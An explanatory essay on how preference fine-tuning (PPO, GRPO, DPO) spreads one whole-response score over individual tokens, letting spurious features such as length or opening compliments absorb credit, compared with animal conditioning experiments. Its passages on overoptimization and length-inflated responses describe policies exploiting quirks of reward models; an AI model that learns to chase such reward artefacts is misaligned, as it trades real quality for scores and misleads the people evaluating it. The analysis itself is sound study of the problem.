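# How preference fine-tuning assigns credit to individual tokens, and which spurious features absorb it

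## What preference fine-tuning rewards, and the terms borrowed from conditioning

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to answer questions by imitating examples. People, or other models standing in for them, compare whole responses, and the team training the model adjusts it to write more like the preferred ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify.

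Suppose someone asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. One answer is "About three weeks." The other is "Good question! Hard-boiled eggs keep for about one week in the fridge, peeled or not. Put them in a covered container and write the date on the lid, so that you won't have to guess." A rater prefers the second answer, which is more accurate (the usual safety advice is a week), much longer, and friendlier. She may have cared only about the accuracy, but the training data contain her choice and not her reasons.

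A causal feature is a property that makes a response better by the standard the trainer intends. A spurious feature is one that correlates with higher scores in training but does not make the response better. The same property can be causal for one prompt and spurious for another. Friendliness adds little to an answer about eggs, but warmth is plausibly part of the help in Lambert's example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Lambert's warm reply is also longer than the blunt one (48 words against 24) and gives more specific advice, so a rater who chose it might have been choosing warmth, length or specificity.

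### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each position, the model uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, and each token is an action.

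The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so trainers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the response has probability 0.01, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.60, with one term for each token. The log-probability of a response can therefore change only if at least one of these terms changes.

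A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Raters often produce several pairs at once by ranking a set of responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, puts the responses of that period at about 500 tokens, so each pair provides only one binary judgment to guide training on roughly a thousand token choices.

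In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the trainer next fits a reward model. This is usually a language model with an altered output: it reads a prompt together with a response and returns a single number, the whole-response score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these scores, written r, to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

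Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores imply an even chance that a rater prefers either answer, a lead of one point implies a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one, and a lead of two points implies 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert describes the reward model as learning which features of a text are better than others, but a single comparison barely constrains which features it learns. A reward model could rank the two egg answers correctly by counting words, checking storage times or detecting an exclamation mark. To distinguish between these possibilities, the trainer needs other pairs in which these properties don't all favour the same answer.

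The last of the basic terms is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and lets the policy maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this kind, and the InstructGPT team applied one at every token, in order to limit overoptimization: high scores for text that people do not in fact like better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model is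 accurate, and that it preserves variety in the answers. It contains no term for features, however. A drift towards correct storage times counts against the policy in the same way as a drift towards exclamation marks.

### Three training algorithms

In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. At each position, a second model, the critic, predicts the final score from the tokens written so far, and this prediction is the baseline. The advantage is the actual score minus this baseline. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved a set distance in the desired direction from its value when the policy wrote the response. Because the critic's prediction varies along the response,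 PPO can give different tokens different advantages. Zhang notes that the quality of these token-level baselines is still in dispute.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. The advantage of a response is its score minus this average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. In the usual form, every token in the response receives that same advantage. GRPO was first used to train models in mathematics, but the company DeepSeek also applied it to human preferences, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

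Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or newly generated responses. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is stronger when the model still ranks the pair incorrectly. DPO ranks responses by β times the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues show that this quantity can serve as a reward, so one network is both policy and reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write the DPO update token by token and find that every token in a response gets the same weight.

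### Credit over time and credit over features

Each of these algorithms must determine, explicitly or by default, which of the many choices in a response a score should strengthen or weaken, a problem called credit assignment. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) notes that RLHF typically gives one reward for the finished response, although the model produced it token by token.

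Credit assignment over time means working out which token earned the score. Zhang measures a token's credit as the average difference in reward between that token and an alternative, given the same preceding text and with the rest of the response generated under the same conditions. In the egg answer, replacing "one" with "three" would presumably lower the reward a lot, while replacing "covered" with "closed" would not lower it. The rater's label contains none of these comparisons. A token's credit also depends on which alternative it is compared with, so it has no single true value.

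In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes a database query with only one wrong column name, and a method that gives every token the same advantage still reinforces all of them, including the wrong name. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about pictures, observes that a high-scoring response may contain stock templates and unsupported explanations along with the words that answer the question. Giving every token the same advantage reinforces all of this text equally.

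Credit assignment over features means determining which property of the text earned the score. Knowing exactly which tokens earned it would not be enough. Suppose the trainer knew that the words "one week" had won the rater over. The phrase is true, specific and cautious, and it may agree with what the rater already believed. Each of these properties implies a different lesson for the next prompt. Other properties, such as the egg answer's length of 35 words, belong to the whole text rather than to particular tokens.

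The distinction matters in practice because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update on the egg answer also slightly changes what the model will write about taxes or chemistry, where the words "one week" are mostly useless. A more general property carries over, such as checking the facts, writing at length or opening with a compliment. Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, classifies methods partly by which stretch of text receives credit, such as a token, a segment or a turn in a conversation. A method could divide credit perfectly among these stretches without determining which property the model has learned to reproduce.

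### Classical and instrumental conditioning

Animals face both problems when they learn what leads to food. The food may arrive some time after whatever led to it, and several things were usually going on beforehand. Psychologists call this kind of learning conditioning and distinguish two forms.

In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, a signal such as a tone comes before an event that matters to the animal, such as food. The food comes whatever the animal does, and after some repetitions the dog salivates at the tone. The tone is a cue, a stimulus that may come to predict a reward or a punishment. The food is the reinforcer, the event that drives the learning. In instrumental conditioning, the reinforcer depends on the animal's action. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever learns to press more often.

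The two forms overlap in practice. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* gives the example of a light that signals when a lever press will produce food. The rat learns to press, but the light has also preceded food each time, so the instrumental procedure includes a classical relation. The two forms can also conflict. The same paper describes an experiment by Hershberger, who built a food bowl that retreated from hungry chicks at twice the speed of their approach and came nearer when they ran away. The chicks had to overcome their tendency to run towards food in order to eat.

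For a language model, the prompt corresponds roughly to the light, the response to the lever press and the score to the food. The conditioning terms are useful here because animal researchers have found that cues compete. An animal can learn less about a cue when it appears with a more noticeable one (overshadowing) or with one that already predicts the outcome (blocking). If accuracy, length and friendliness compete in a similar way, the animal results may help predict which of them a model will pick up.

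The comparison with conditioning is strained, though, because an animal observes a cue that someone else presents, while a language model produces the rewarded feature itself. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides how often a tone sounds and whether a light comes with it. Under PPO and GRPO, the policy determines how often friendliness appears and which other features appear with it, and training changes both. A policy that never opens with a compliment can't be rewarded for doing so, and if every response opens with one, a group-based method such as GRPO has no responses without one to compare them with. DPO is closer to an experimenter's schedule because it trains on a fixed set of pairs.

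Pavlovian conditioning describes the reward model better than it describes the policy. The reward model is given finished texts, each with many properties, and learns to predict a judgment that it cannot influence. This suggests that findings on competing cues should carry over more readily to reward models than to policies, with DPO somewhere in between because one network serves as both. This argument is based on the structure of the task, and only experiments on the models themselves can confirm it.

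### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical derivations start from an update rule and prove what follows under stated assumptions. The conclusions are certain, but their relevance depends on how well the assumptions describe a real training run. Experiments on animals and on the brain can show that cues compete for credit and under what conditions. Because these results are about animals, applying them to a language model is an inference, which is stronger the more closely the animal's update rule resembles the model's.

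Training experiments with planted features are the most direct test of cause. A researcher adds a known, irrelevant property to the preferred responses, trains a model on them and measures how much of the property the model adopts. The planted property is usually cruder than anything in ordinary data, so the size of the effect may not transfer to ordinary training. Measuring existing reward models and tuned models avoids this artificiality but gives the researcher less control. If a finished model favours long answers, the cause could be a quirk of the preference pairs, raters who wanted more detail, or a tendency from earlier training, and outsiders can seldom inspect the data to find out.

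Reports from deployed chatbots show that a problem reaches users, but they rarely isolate its source, because companies tend to change several things between versions. Tests of remedies give more indirect evidence. If a spurious habit fades once each sentence has its own score, or once the trainer balances the data for length, that supports the corresponding diagnosis, although a remedy can also work for reasons its designers did not have in mind.

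## How the training mathematics spreads one score over every token

The trainer wants to raise the average score of the responses that the policy writes. For one prompt x, this average is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The scores themselves don't depend on the policy's parameters, so a change to the parameters can raise J only by moving probability towards high-scoring responses. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of J is Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π(y | x), which has far too many terms to compute. However, ∇π equals π · ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy. The trainer can estimate that average from a few samples:

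∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ] = E[ r(x, y) · Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here E is the average over sampled responses, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before position t. The last step splits the log-probability of the response into one term per token. In their survey, Wang and colleagues trace this estimator to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm.

The score r(x, y) has no token index t. It multiplies the whole sum, so every token in a sampled response gets the same multiplier, whether it is part of the storage time in the egg answer or is the exclamation mark.

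Subtracting a baseline b from the score doesn't alter this. The multiplier becomes the advantage, r − b. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so the average of b · ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t) over the possible tokens is b · ∇1 = 0. The baseline leaves the expected update unchanged but makes single updates less erratic. The proof requires that b not depend on the token chosen at position t or on anything after it.

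The same multiplier changes some tokens more than others. A language model computes a number for each candidate token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the chosen token had probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a push of only 0.01 times the advantage, while one with probability 0.3 gets 0.7 times. In the egg answer, "week" is nearly forced after "about one", so it hardly changes. The opening "Good question!" shares the probability with many other possible openings, so it changes much more.

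Averaging over many samples also separates each token's credit from that of the others. If the baseline is accurate, the average multiplier for a token, given the text so far, is the expected score after that token minus the expected score before it. This difference is the token's true advantage. A single response gives almost no information about it, because all tokens in that response share the same multiplier.

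### One useful choice among 500 irrelevant ones

Suppose the score is 1 if the policy picks the right option at one binary choice and 0 if it picks the wrong one. Both options have probability 0.5, and the baseline is 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the right option's logit is +0.5 when the policy picks that option and −0.5 when it doesn't. The advantage takes the same two values, so the product of gradient and advantage is always 0.25, and every sample pushes this choice in the correct direction.

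If we add 500 other binary choices, each independent of the score and with its own parameter, the product for each is +0.25 or −0.25 equally often. The expected update for each is therefore 0, and the variance per sample is 0.0625. Averaging over 16 samples reduces the variance to about 0.0039 per choice, so the expected squared noise across all 500 is about 1.95. That is about 31 times the squared signal of 0.0625, and the two become equal only at 500 samples.

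The ratio of noise to signal is the number of irrelevant choices divided by the number of samples. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. If every token were an irrelevant choice, the signal would match the noise only after 23,000 samples. This overstates the difficulty, because many tokens are nearly forced, but *VL Norm* (2025) did find that gradient variance grew in proportion to response length. It compared the gradients of single responses with the mean gradient of 128 responses. Zhang calls equal credit for all tokens a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter responses.

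More samples remove this kind of error, but not the effect of a feature that correlates with the score. Suppose that a set of scored responses contains a binary feature, such as a friendly phrase in place of a neutral one, that agrees with the score 60 per cent of the time. Its expected update is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, a fifth of the update for the causal choice, and it stays at 0.05 however many samples the trainer collects.

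If the feature recurs at 20 positions and one shared parameter governs all of them, the 20 updates add up to 1.0, four times the update for the causal choice. A stylistic habit that only weakly predicts the score can therefore get a larger first update than the single word that made the answer right. This comparison covers only the first update, because features that predict the same score compete as training continues.

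Where the 60 per cent comes from matters a great deal. Suppose the policy writes its own training responses, makes the causal choice first, and then tends to add an exclamation mark when it has chosen well. The exclamation mark goes along with high scores, but the score is already settled when the policy writes it. The argument for the baseline applies again, and the expected update is zero. In freshly written text, a feature gets credit on average only if it changes the expected score. That can happen because the reward model pays for the feature directly, or because the feature makes a good choice more likely later in the response. (With fresh text the total of 1.0 is also slightly too high. Twenty independent, evenly balanced choices can each agree with one binary score at most about 59 per cent of the time, which gives 0.88.)

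A fixed set of responses, which is what DPO usually trains on, offers this protection only if the model being trained wrote them, and only until training changes the model. DPO's first update gives every token of the preferred response a weight of +β/2 and every token of the rejected one a weight of −β/2, which are the advantages in the example times β. If people or other models wrote the pairs, a feature that merely accompanies good answers gets credit as though it had helped to produce them.

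### GRPO and the division by length

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question under GRPO, and two score 1 while the other six score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the two correct answers gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers get the same score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias because such questions are either very easy or very hard. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), when groups are large, GRPO in effect raises 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the share of correct answers. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01, so a question that the policy almost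 always fails gets about five times the weight of one it answers correctly half the time.

The formula gives two responses with reward-model scores of 1.00 and 1.02 advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 3. When responses are about equally good, small differences in score probably reflect quirks of the reward model more than quality, and dividing by the standard deviation makes them count as much as large differences. This is an inference from the formula, since experiments on these normalisations have mostly used right-or-wrong scores rather than preference scores.

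The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so each token's weight is the advantage divided by the number of tokens. For example, a policy might be equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000 in a response that has already gone wrong and will have an advantage of −0.58 either way. The token at which it makes that choice gets a penalty of 0.0058 if it stops and 0.00058 if it continues, so the update makes continuing more probable. For correct answers, the same division makes stopping early more probable.

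Length can absorb credit even when the score does not depend on it. Dividing by the final length changes the expected update from the one derived, because that length depends on tokens the policy has yet to generate.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics, with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer as scores rose under both methods, but with GRPO they kept growing after scores began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth, and its wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter than GRPO's. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length explains part of the growth that other researchers had often read as a sign of developing reasoning ability.

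The problem affects PPO code as well as GRPO. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations and found the division by response length in all of them, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

Later results are mixed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when GRPO trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Dividing by response length would predict this, but hard questions could also produce long wrong answers. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear performance gain from Dr. GRPO over GRPO in models that search for information before answering, and left the reason open. *VL Norm* argues that dividing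 by length offsets the greater variance of long responses.

Several teams have nonetheless moved away from it. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral divide by the total number of tokens across many responses, so each token has the same weight whatever response it is in. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but not more accurate.

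### PPO and its critic

Let V_t be the critic's prediction of the final score from the prompt and the tokens before position t. PPO combines these predictions by a formula called generalized advantage estimation. If the only reward R comes at the last position T, and the trainer doesn't discount later rewards, the advantage is

A_t = (V_{t+1} − V_t) + λ(V_{t+2} − V_{t+1}) + … + λ^(T−t) · (R − V_T)

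The terms before the last are changes in the critic's prediction, and the last is its final error. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the formula looks. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V_t. At λ = 0, a token before the last one gets only the immediate change, V_{t+1} − V_t. (The KL penalty, where the trainer applies it at every token, is the one part of the reward that is specific to a token from the start.)

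*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) describes setting λ = 0.95 without discounting as common practice in RLHF. The direct weight of the final reward then halves about every 14 tokens back from the end. At 100 tokens before the end, it is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. In a 500-token response, the score therefore has a noticeable direct effect on only the last few dozen tokens. Nearly all the credit for earlier tokens comes from changes in the critic's predictions.

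λ also determines how the critic's errors affect the update. At λ = 1, V_t is a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token, so its errors add noise but leave the expected update correct. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes V_{t+1}, which does depend on the chosen token, so the critic's errors can bias the update. If the critic has learned that compliments precede high scores, the tokens of a compliment get a positive advantage almost regardless of how the response ends. In PPO, both the reward model and the critic can therefore pick up a spurious feature.

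Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance document such an error. Many teams start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which was trained only on finished responses and tends to score unfinished ones lower. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response nears completion, whatever the content. These rises add up to a positive advantage that is largest for the earliest tokens. When the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics with such a critic, its responses shortened drastically and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers did not take length into account, so the team attributed the collapse to the advantages.

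Two changes prevented it: training the critic on the starting policy's responses beforehand, and using λ = 1 for the critic's training targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy. With both changes, the model solved 41.9 per cent of competition problems, compared with 5.6 per cent under ordinary PPO. Using λ = 1 for the policy as well lowered the score to 29.4 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent at λ = 0.95 and 41.9 per cent at λ = 0.99, so the noisier estimate can also hurt performance.

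A well-prepared critic can still be wrong about individual steps. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked a PPO critic against direct estimates of the probability of success. They stopped each response at nine points, had the policy complete it 128 times from each, and counted how often the completions were correct. In one response, the estimated probability fell by 0.992 across the false claim "The only solution is x=0", but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

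Over the whole sample, the critic predicted the direction of change correctly 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last, no better than chance. The experiment used mathematics with right-or-wrong scores, and preference scores may be easier or harder to predict midway. But it shows that a method can give each token its own number without those numbers reflecting which tokens mattered.

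### DPO's implicit token reward

Although DPO's update gives every token in a response the same weight, the trained model yields a different number for each token, the implicit token reward:

β · log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

The log ratio of a token's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model is positive if training made the token more probable, and negative if training made it less probable. DPO ranks responses by the sum of these log ratios over each response's tokens.

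Equal weights can produce unequal token rewards for several reasons. Training changes the reward of an uncertain token more than that of a token the context nearly determines. If the preferred and rejected responses begin with the same words, the positive and negative updates on those words cancel exactly, so the net update starts at the first token that differs. In the egg pair, that is the first token, "Good" against "About", so the opening compliment gets a full share of the update before any storage time appears. Finally, a token that occurs in similar contexts in preferred and rejected responses is pushed in both directions, while one that occurs mostly in preferred responses accumulates positive updates.

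Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, made a stronger claim: that DPO learns token-level credit assignment from whole-response labels. Their derivation treats each token as an action that may have its own reward r_t. For the policy that best trades off total reward against the KL penalty, they obtain

β · log( π*(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ) = r_t + V*_{t+1} − V*_t

where π* is that best policy and V* is the total reward it can expect from a given point on, including the penalty. The right-hand side is the advantage of the token. At its optimum, therefore, DPO's implicit token reward is the quantity that PPO's critic is supposed to help estimate. This part is a theorem. It describes the best possible policy for some token reward, and the paper notes that the training data determine how closely the learned advantage matches the one for the true reward.

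The evidence from a trained model is an illustrative example. The team trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. One post was about a job interview, and its writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The team took a correct summary of this post, changed the offer to 250,000 and the position to a management role, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The false salary and position stood out, while the other tokens kept roughly the same colour as in the original summary.

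This shows that a model trained on whole-response labels can react to an error at the place where it occurs. The authors called the evidence qualitative and asked for larger studies. The illustration also covers only factual errors that contradict the post, so it doesn't show whether tokens that merely accompanied preferred summaries would also stand out, which is the important case for spurious features.

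In a second experiment in the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play and extends the most probable ones. They showed that for an optimal DPO policy this amounts to searching for high reward. With five candidates, the summaries beat the preferred human-labelled ones 10 to 15 per cent more often. With more than five, they became extremely long and won less often, even though the judge, GPT-4, is known to favour length. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of overoptimization. If so, the implicit reward contained a preference for length that didn't show up in a moderate search.

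A good token can have a negative implicit reward. Averaged over text from the reference model, the implicit reward is −β times a KL divergence, so the average is negative whenever the fine-tuned model differs from the reference model. Implicit rewards are therefore informative only when compared between tokens or responses.

### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

Even perfect knowledge of which responses people prefer doesn't determine what each token is worth. Take any token reward r_t and any function Φ that assigns a number to each partial text, and define

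r′_t = r_t + Φ_{t+1} − Φ_t

When the new rewards are added up over a response, each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only Φ at the end, which is set to zero, and Φ at the prompt remain. Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so Φ at the prompt cancels when they are compared. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore gives the same probabilities for r and r′. Changing rewards in this way is called potential-based shaping, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it also leaves the best policy unchanged.

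Suppose the three words "for one week" have rewards of 0, 2 and 0, because the rater cared about the number. Setting Φ to 2 after the first word, and to 0 elsewhere, changes the rewards to 2, 0 and 0. Setting it to −5 after the first word instead gives −5, 7 and 0. The total is 2 each time, so comparing whole responses can't distinguish these assignments, even though they divide the reward differently among the words.

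DPO's formula does single out one assignment. Because the model's probabilities must add up to one at each position, Φ must equal V*. But V* depends on what the reference model is likely to write next. Suppose the reference model usually gives the correct storage time after a friendly opening and the wrong one after a curt opening. The words "Good question!" then raise the expected score and take much of the credit, and the correct number adds little. This is accurate as a prediction of the score, but it credits the friendly opening for an answer that was good because it was correct.

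Real preference data are also limited, so many different policies fit the pairs about equally well. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, accept the view of DPO's token reward as an advantage, but argue that whole-response feedback "fails to directly attribute the overall preference to specific tokens". They add their own token weights for models that describe images.

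Zhang's survey proves a more general limit on what recorded data can show. Suppose a hidden coin toss always determined which of two actions a model took, and the reward was 1 every time. The record would be consistent with the first action either raising or lowering the average reward by one half, because it would not show what the other action would have earned for either result of the toss. More records of the same kind would not settle even the sign of the credit. The trainer would have to return to the same point, try both actions and compare the results.

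## Animal experiments on delayed reward

Delaying food can harm an animal's learning because its memory of what it did fades or because it credits something else that happened while it waited. Only the second problem has a parallel in language model training, since the software keeps an exact record of every token until the score arrives. It therefore matters how much of the harm each problem causes.

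### How quickly delay weakens learning

Some early experiments found that delaying a reward did not impair learning. *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient* (Perin, 1943) cites one by Watson, in which animals learned to dig through sawdust to reach food equally well whether they could eat at once or only after 30 seconds. In another early study, a delay of five minutes made no difference. The place where the animals waited may have helped them learn. A place or sound that regularly comes before food can become rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, so an animal that waits in such a place gets a kind of reward immediately.

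In a harder task, Grice (1948) had rats choose between a black stimulus and a white one, only one of which led to food. The rat then waited between zero and ten seconds in surroundings that were the same grey after either choice, so nothing there signalled whether food was coming. Learning became much harder with each increase in delay, and most rats with a ten-second delay never learned which colour to choose. Psychologists concluded from this and similar experiments that animals learn little from a reward that comes more than a few seconds late.

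The decline in learning with delay is called the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* measured it within sequences of behaviour, in eight rats from each of two strains. For responses at various distances from a reward, the researchers calculated the probability that the rat would repeat the response somewhere in the next interval between rewards. They fitted an exponential curve:

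influence = c · e^(−kt) + b

Here t is the time between the response and the reward, and k determines how fast the reward's influence fades as t grows. b is the probability that the rat repeats the response however long before the reward it came, and c is the extra probability for a response immediately before the reward. In both strains the curve started at about 0.6. A reward thus strengthened a stretch of recent behaviour, including any part that played no role in producing the food.

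Animals can learn a new action even when every reward is delayed. Lattal and Gleeson (1990) found that pigeons learned to peck a key, and rats to press a lever, with delays of up to 30 seconds. The experimenters gave no signal during the delay and did not first train the action in small steps. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats received food 0, 10 or 20 seconds after pressing one of two levers, while the other lever did nothing. Every group came to press the working lever more, but the delayed groups learned more slowly.

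These results don't contradict Grice's, because the tasks require different memories. His rats had to remember which of two colours they had chosen on each trial. A rat with a lever only has to learn that pressing is better than its other behaviours, and it may press again while it waits, so some presses come shortly before food. How much a given delay impairs learning therefore depends on what the animal has to tell apart, and no single maximum delay applies to every task.

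### Revusky's account of interference

In 1971 Revusky proposed that delays hinder learning mainly because of the events that occur during them, rather than the passage of time itself. While an animal waits, it sees, hears and does other things, and it may associate these with the food or with its earlier choice. These associations interfere with the one between choice and food, and a longer delay does more harm because it usually contains more events. An animal that encounters few competing events should therefore learn across much longer delays.

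Lett tested this with a T-maze, in which a rat runs down an alley and turns left or right. After the rat chose, the experimenter moved it to its home cage for the delay, then returned it to the maze and fed it there if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned which way to turn despite the long delay. Revusky's explanation is that animals associate events more readily if they happen in the same place. The rat both turned and ate in the maze, so whatever it did in its cage interfered little with associating the two. Lett points out that no other theory had predicted this result.

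However, the procedure may also have helped the rat remember its choice, because being picked up straight after choosing is a striking event. Putting the rat back in the maze may also have reminded it of the turn it had taken. Lett herself later explained her T-maze results by such reminders. If the rat recalls its choice just as it begins to eat, the association doesn't have to span the delay.

Rats also learn to avoid a taste that they sampled several hours before becoming ill, sometimes after a single experience. They readily associate tastes with illness but not with electric shocks, and sights and sounds with shocks but not with illness. Revusky's explanation for learning over such long delays is that few of the sights and sounds between the taste and the illness interfere with the association, and a rat that eats nothing else meets no competing taste. But animals may also have evolved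 a special ability to learn about poisons, with a memory for tastes that fades more slowly, so taste aversion alone can't show whether delays weaken learning because of interference or because of the passage of time itself.

The lever experiment with hippocampal lesions tested a related idea, that an animal's surroundings compete with the lever press for credit. The hippocampus is a brain structure that helps an animal represent its surroundings, so if they do compete, delay should reduce pressing less in rats with a damaged hippocampus, and it did. Damaged rats pressed less than healthy ones when food came immediately, but about as often when it came late. With a 20-second delay they pressed slightly more, although that difference was not statistically significant by itself. These results support the interference account only moderately, since the effect of delay was smaller partly because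 the damaged rats pressed less without any delay.

### Marking a choice with a striking event

Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas (1979) found that an event could help rats learn from a delayed reward even if it carried no information about the reward. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes their experiments. In the first, the experimenter picked up each rat immediately after its choice in a T-maze and put it in a box or its home cage for 60 seconds. The experimenter then moved the rat to the start of the maze, where it got food if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned well. The researchers proposed that being picked up made a rat search its memory for the cause, which marked the choice in memory. When the food came a minute later, the rat would search its memory again and be more likely to find the marked choice.

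The experimenter picked the rats up after wrong choices as well as right ones, so handling could not simply have served as an early reward for the right choice. In a later experiment, some rats got two seconds of light or noise instead of handling. The handling, light and noise groups all learned, and light and noise worked better than handling. A control group that got none of the three did not learn. An electronic timer controlled the light and noise, so the experimenter had little chance to favour the correct choice unintentionally.

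A striking event might instead have made the rats more alert in general. To test this, the researchers delayed the event until 30 seconds after the choice, which brought it closer to the food. If alertness explained the effect, these rats should have learned at least as well as those given the event earlier, but they learned significantly more slowly. A second handling at the end of the delay might also have reminded the rats of the first, and so of their choice. Thomas and colleagues (1983) removed the second event, and the rats learned equally well.

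Also in 1983, a burst of noise immediately before the choice worked as well as one immediately after it, which complicates the idea of a backward search through memory. The researchers suggested that noise also directs attention to whatever the rat meets next, here the black and white arms of the maze. They then painted both arms grey and left black and white only on the doors, which the rats had already passed when the noise came. The rats still learned, so attention to what came next can't explain the whole effect.

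Edgar tried to reproduce marking in pigeons that chose between visual stimuli. In eight experiments with separate trials, an extra event after the choice did not help. Edgar suggested that the stimuli, which lit up at the start of each trial, may already have attracted all the attention the birds could give. Marking had a clear effect in three further experiments, in which the stimuli stayed on and nothing signalled the start of a trial.

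Language model training has no direct equivalent of marking, because it doesn't depend on how memorable a token is. Uncertain tokens get larger updates than nearly forced ones, but this depends on the token's own probability, not on anything that happens after it. The parallel is closer when a person rates a long response from memory, since a striking sentence may be easier to remember and affect the label. This is a guess, because the marking experiments tested rats and pigeons on their own choices.

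### Superstition in pigeons

Skinner (1948), in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, removed the connection between action and reward. Whatever the hungry pigeons did, a clock gave them five seconds of access to food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise, another pushed its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads from side to side.

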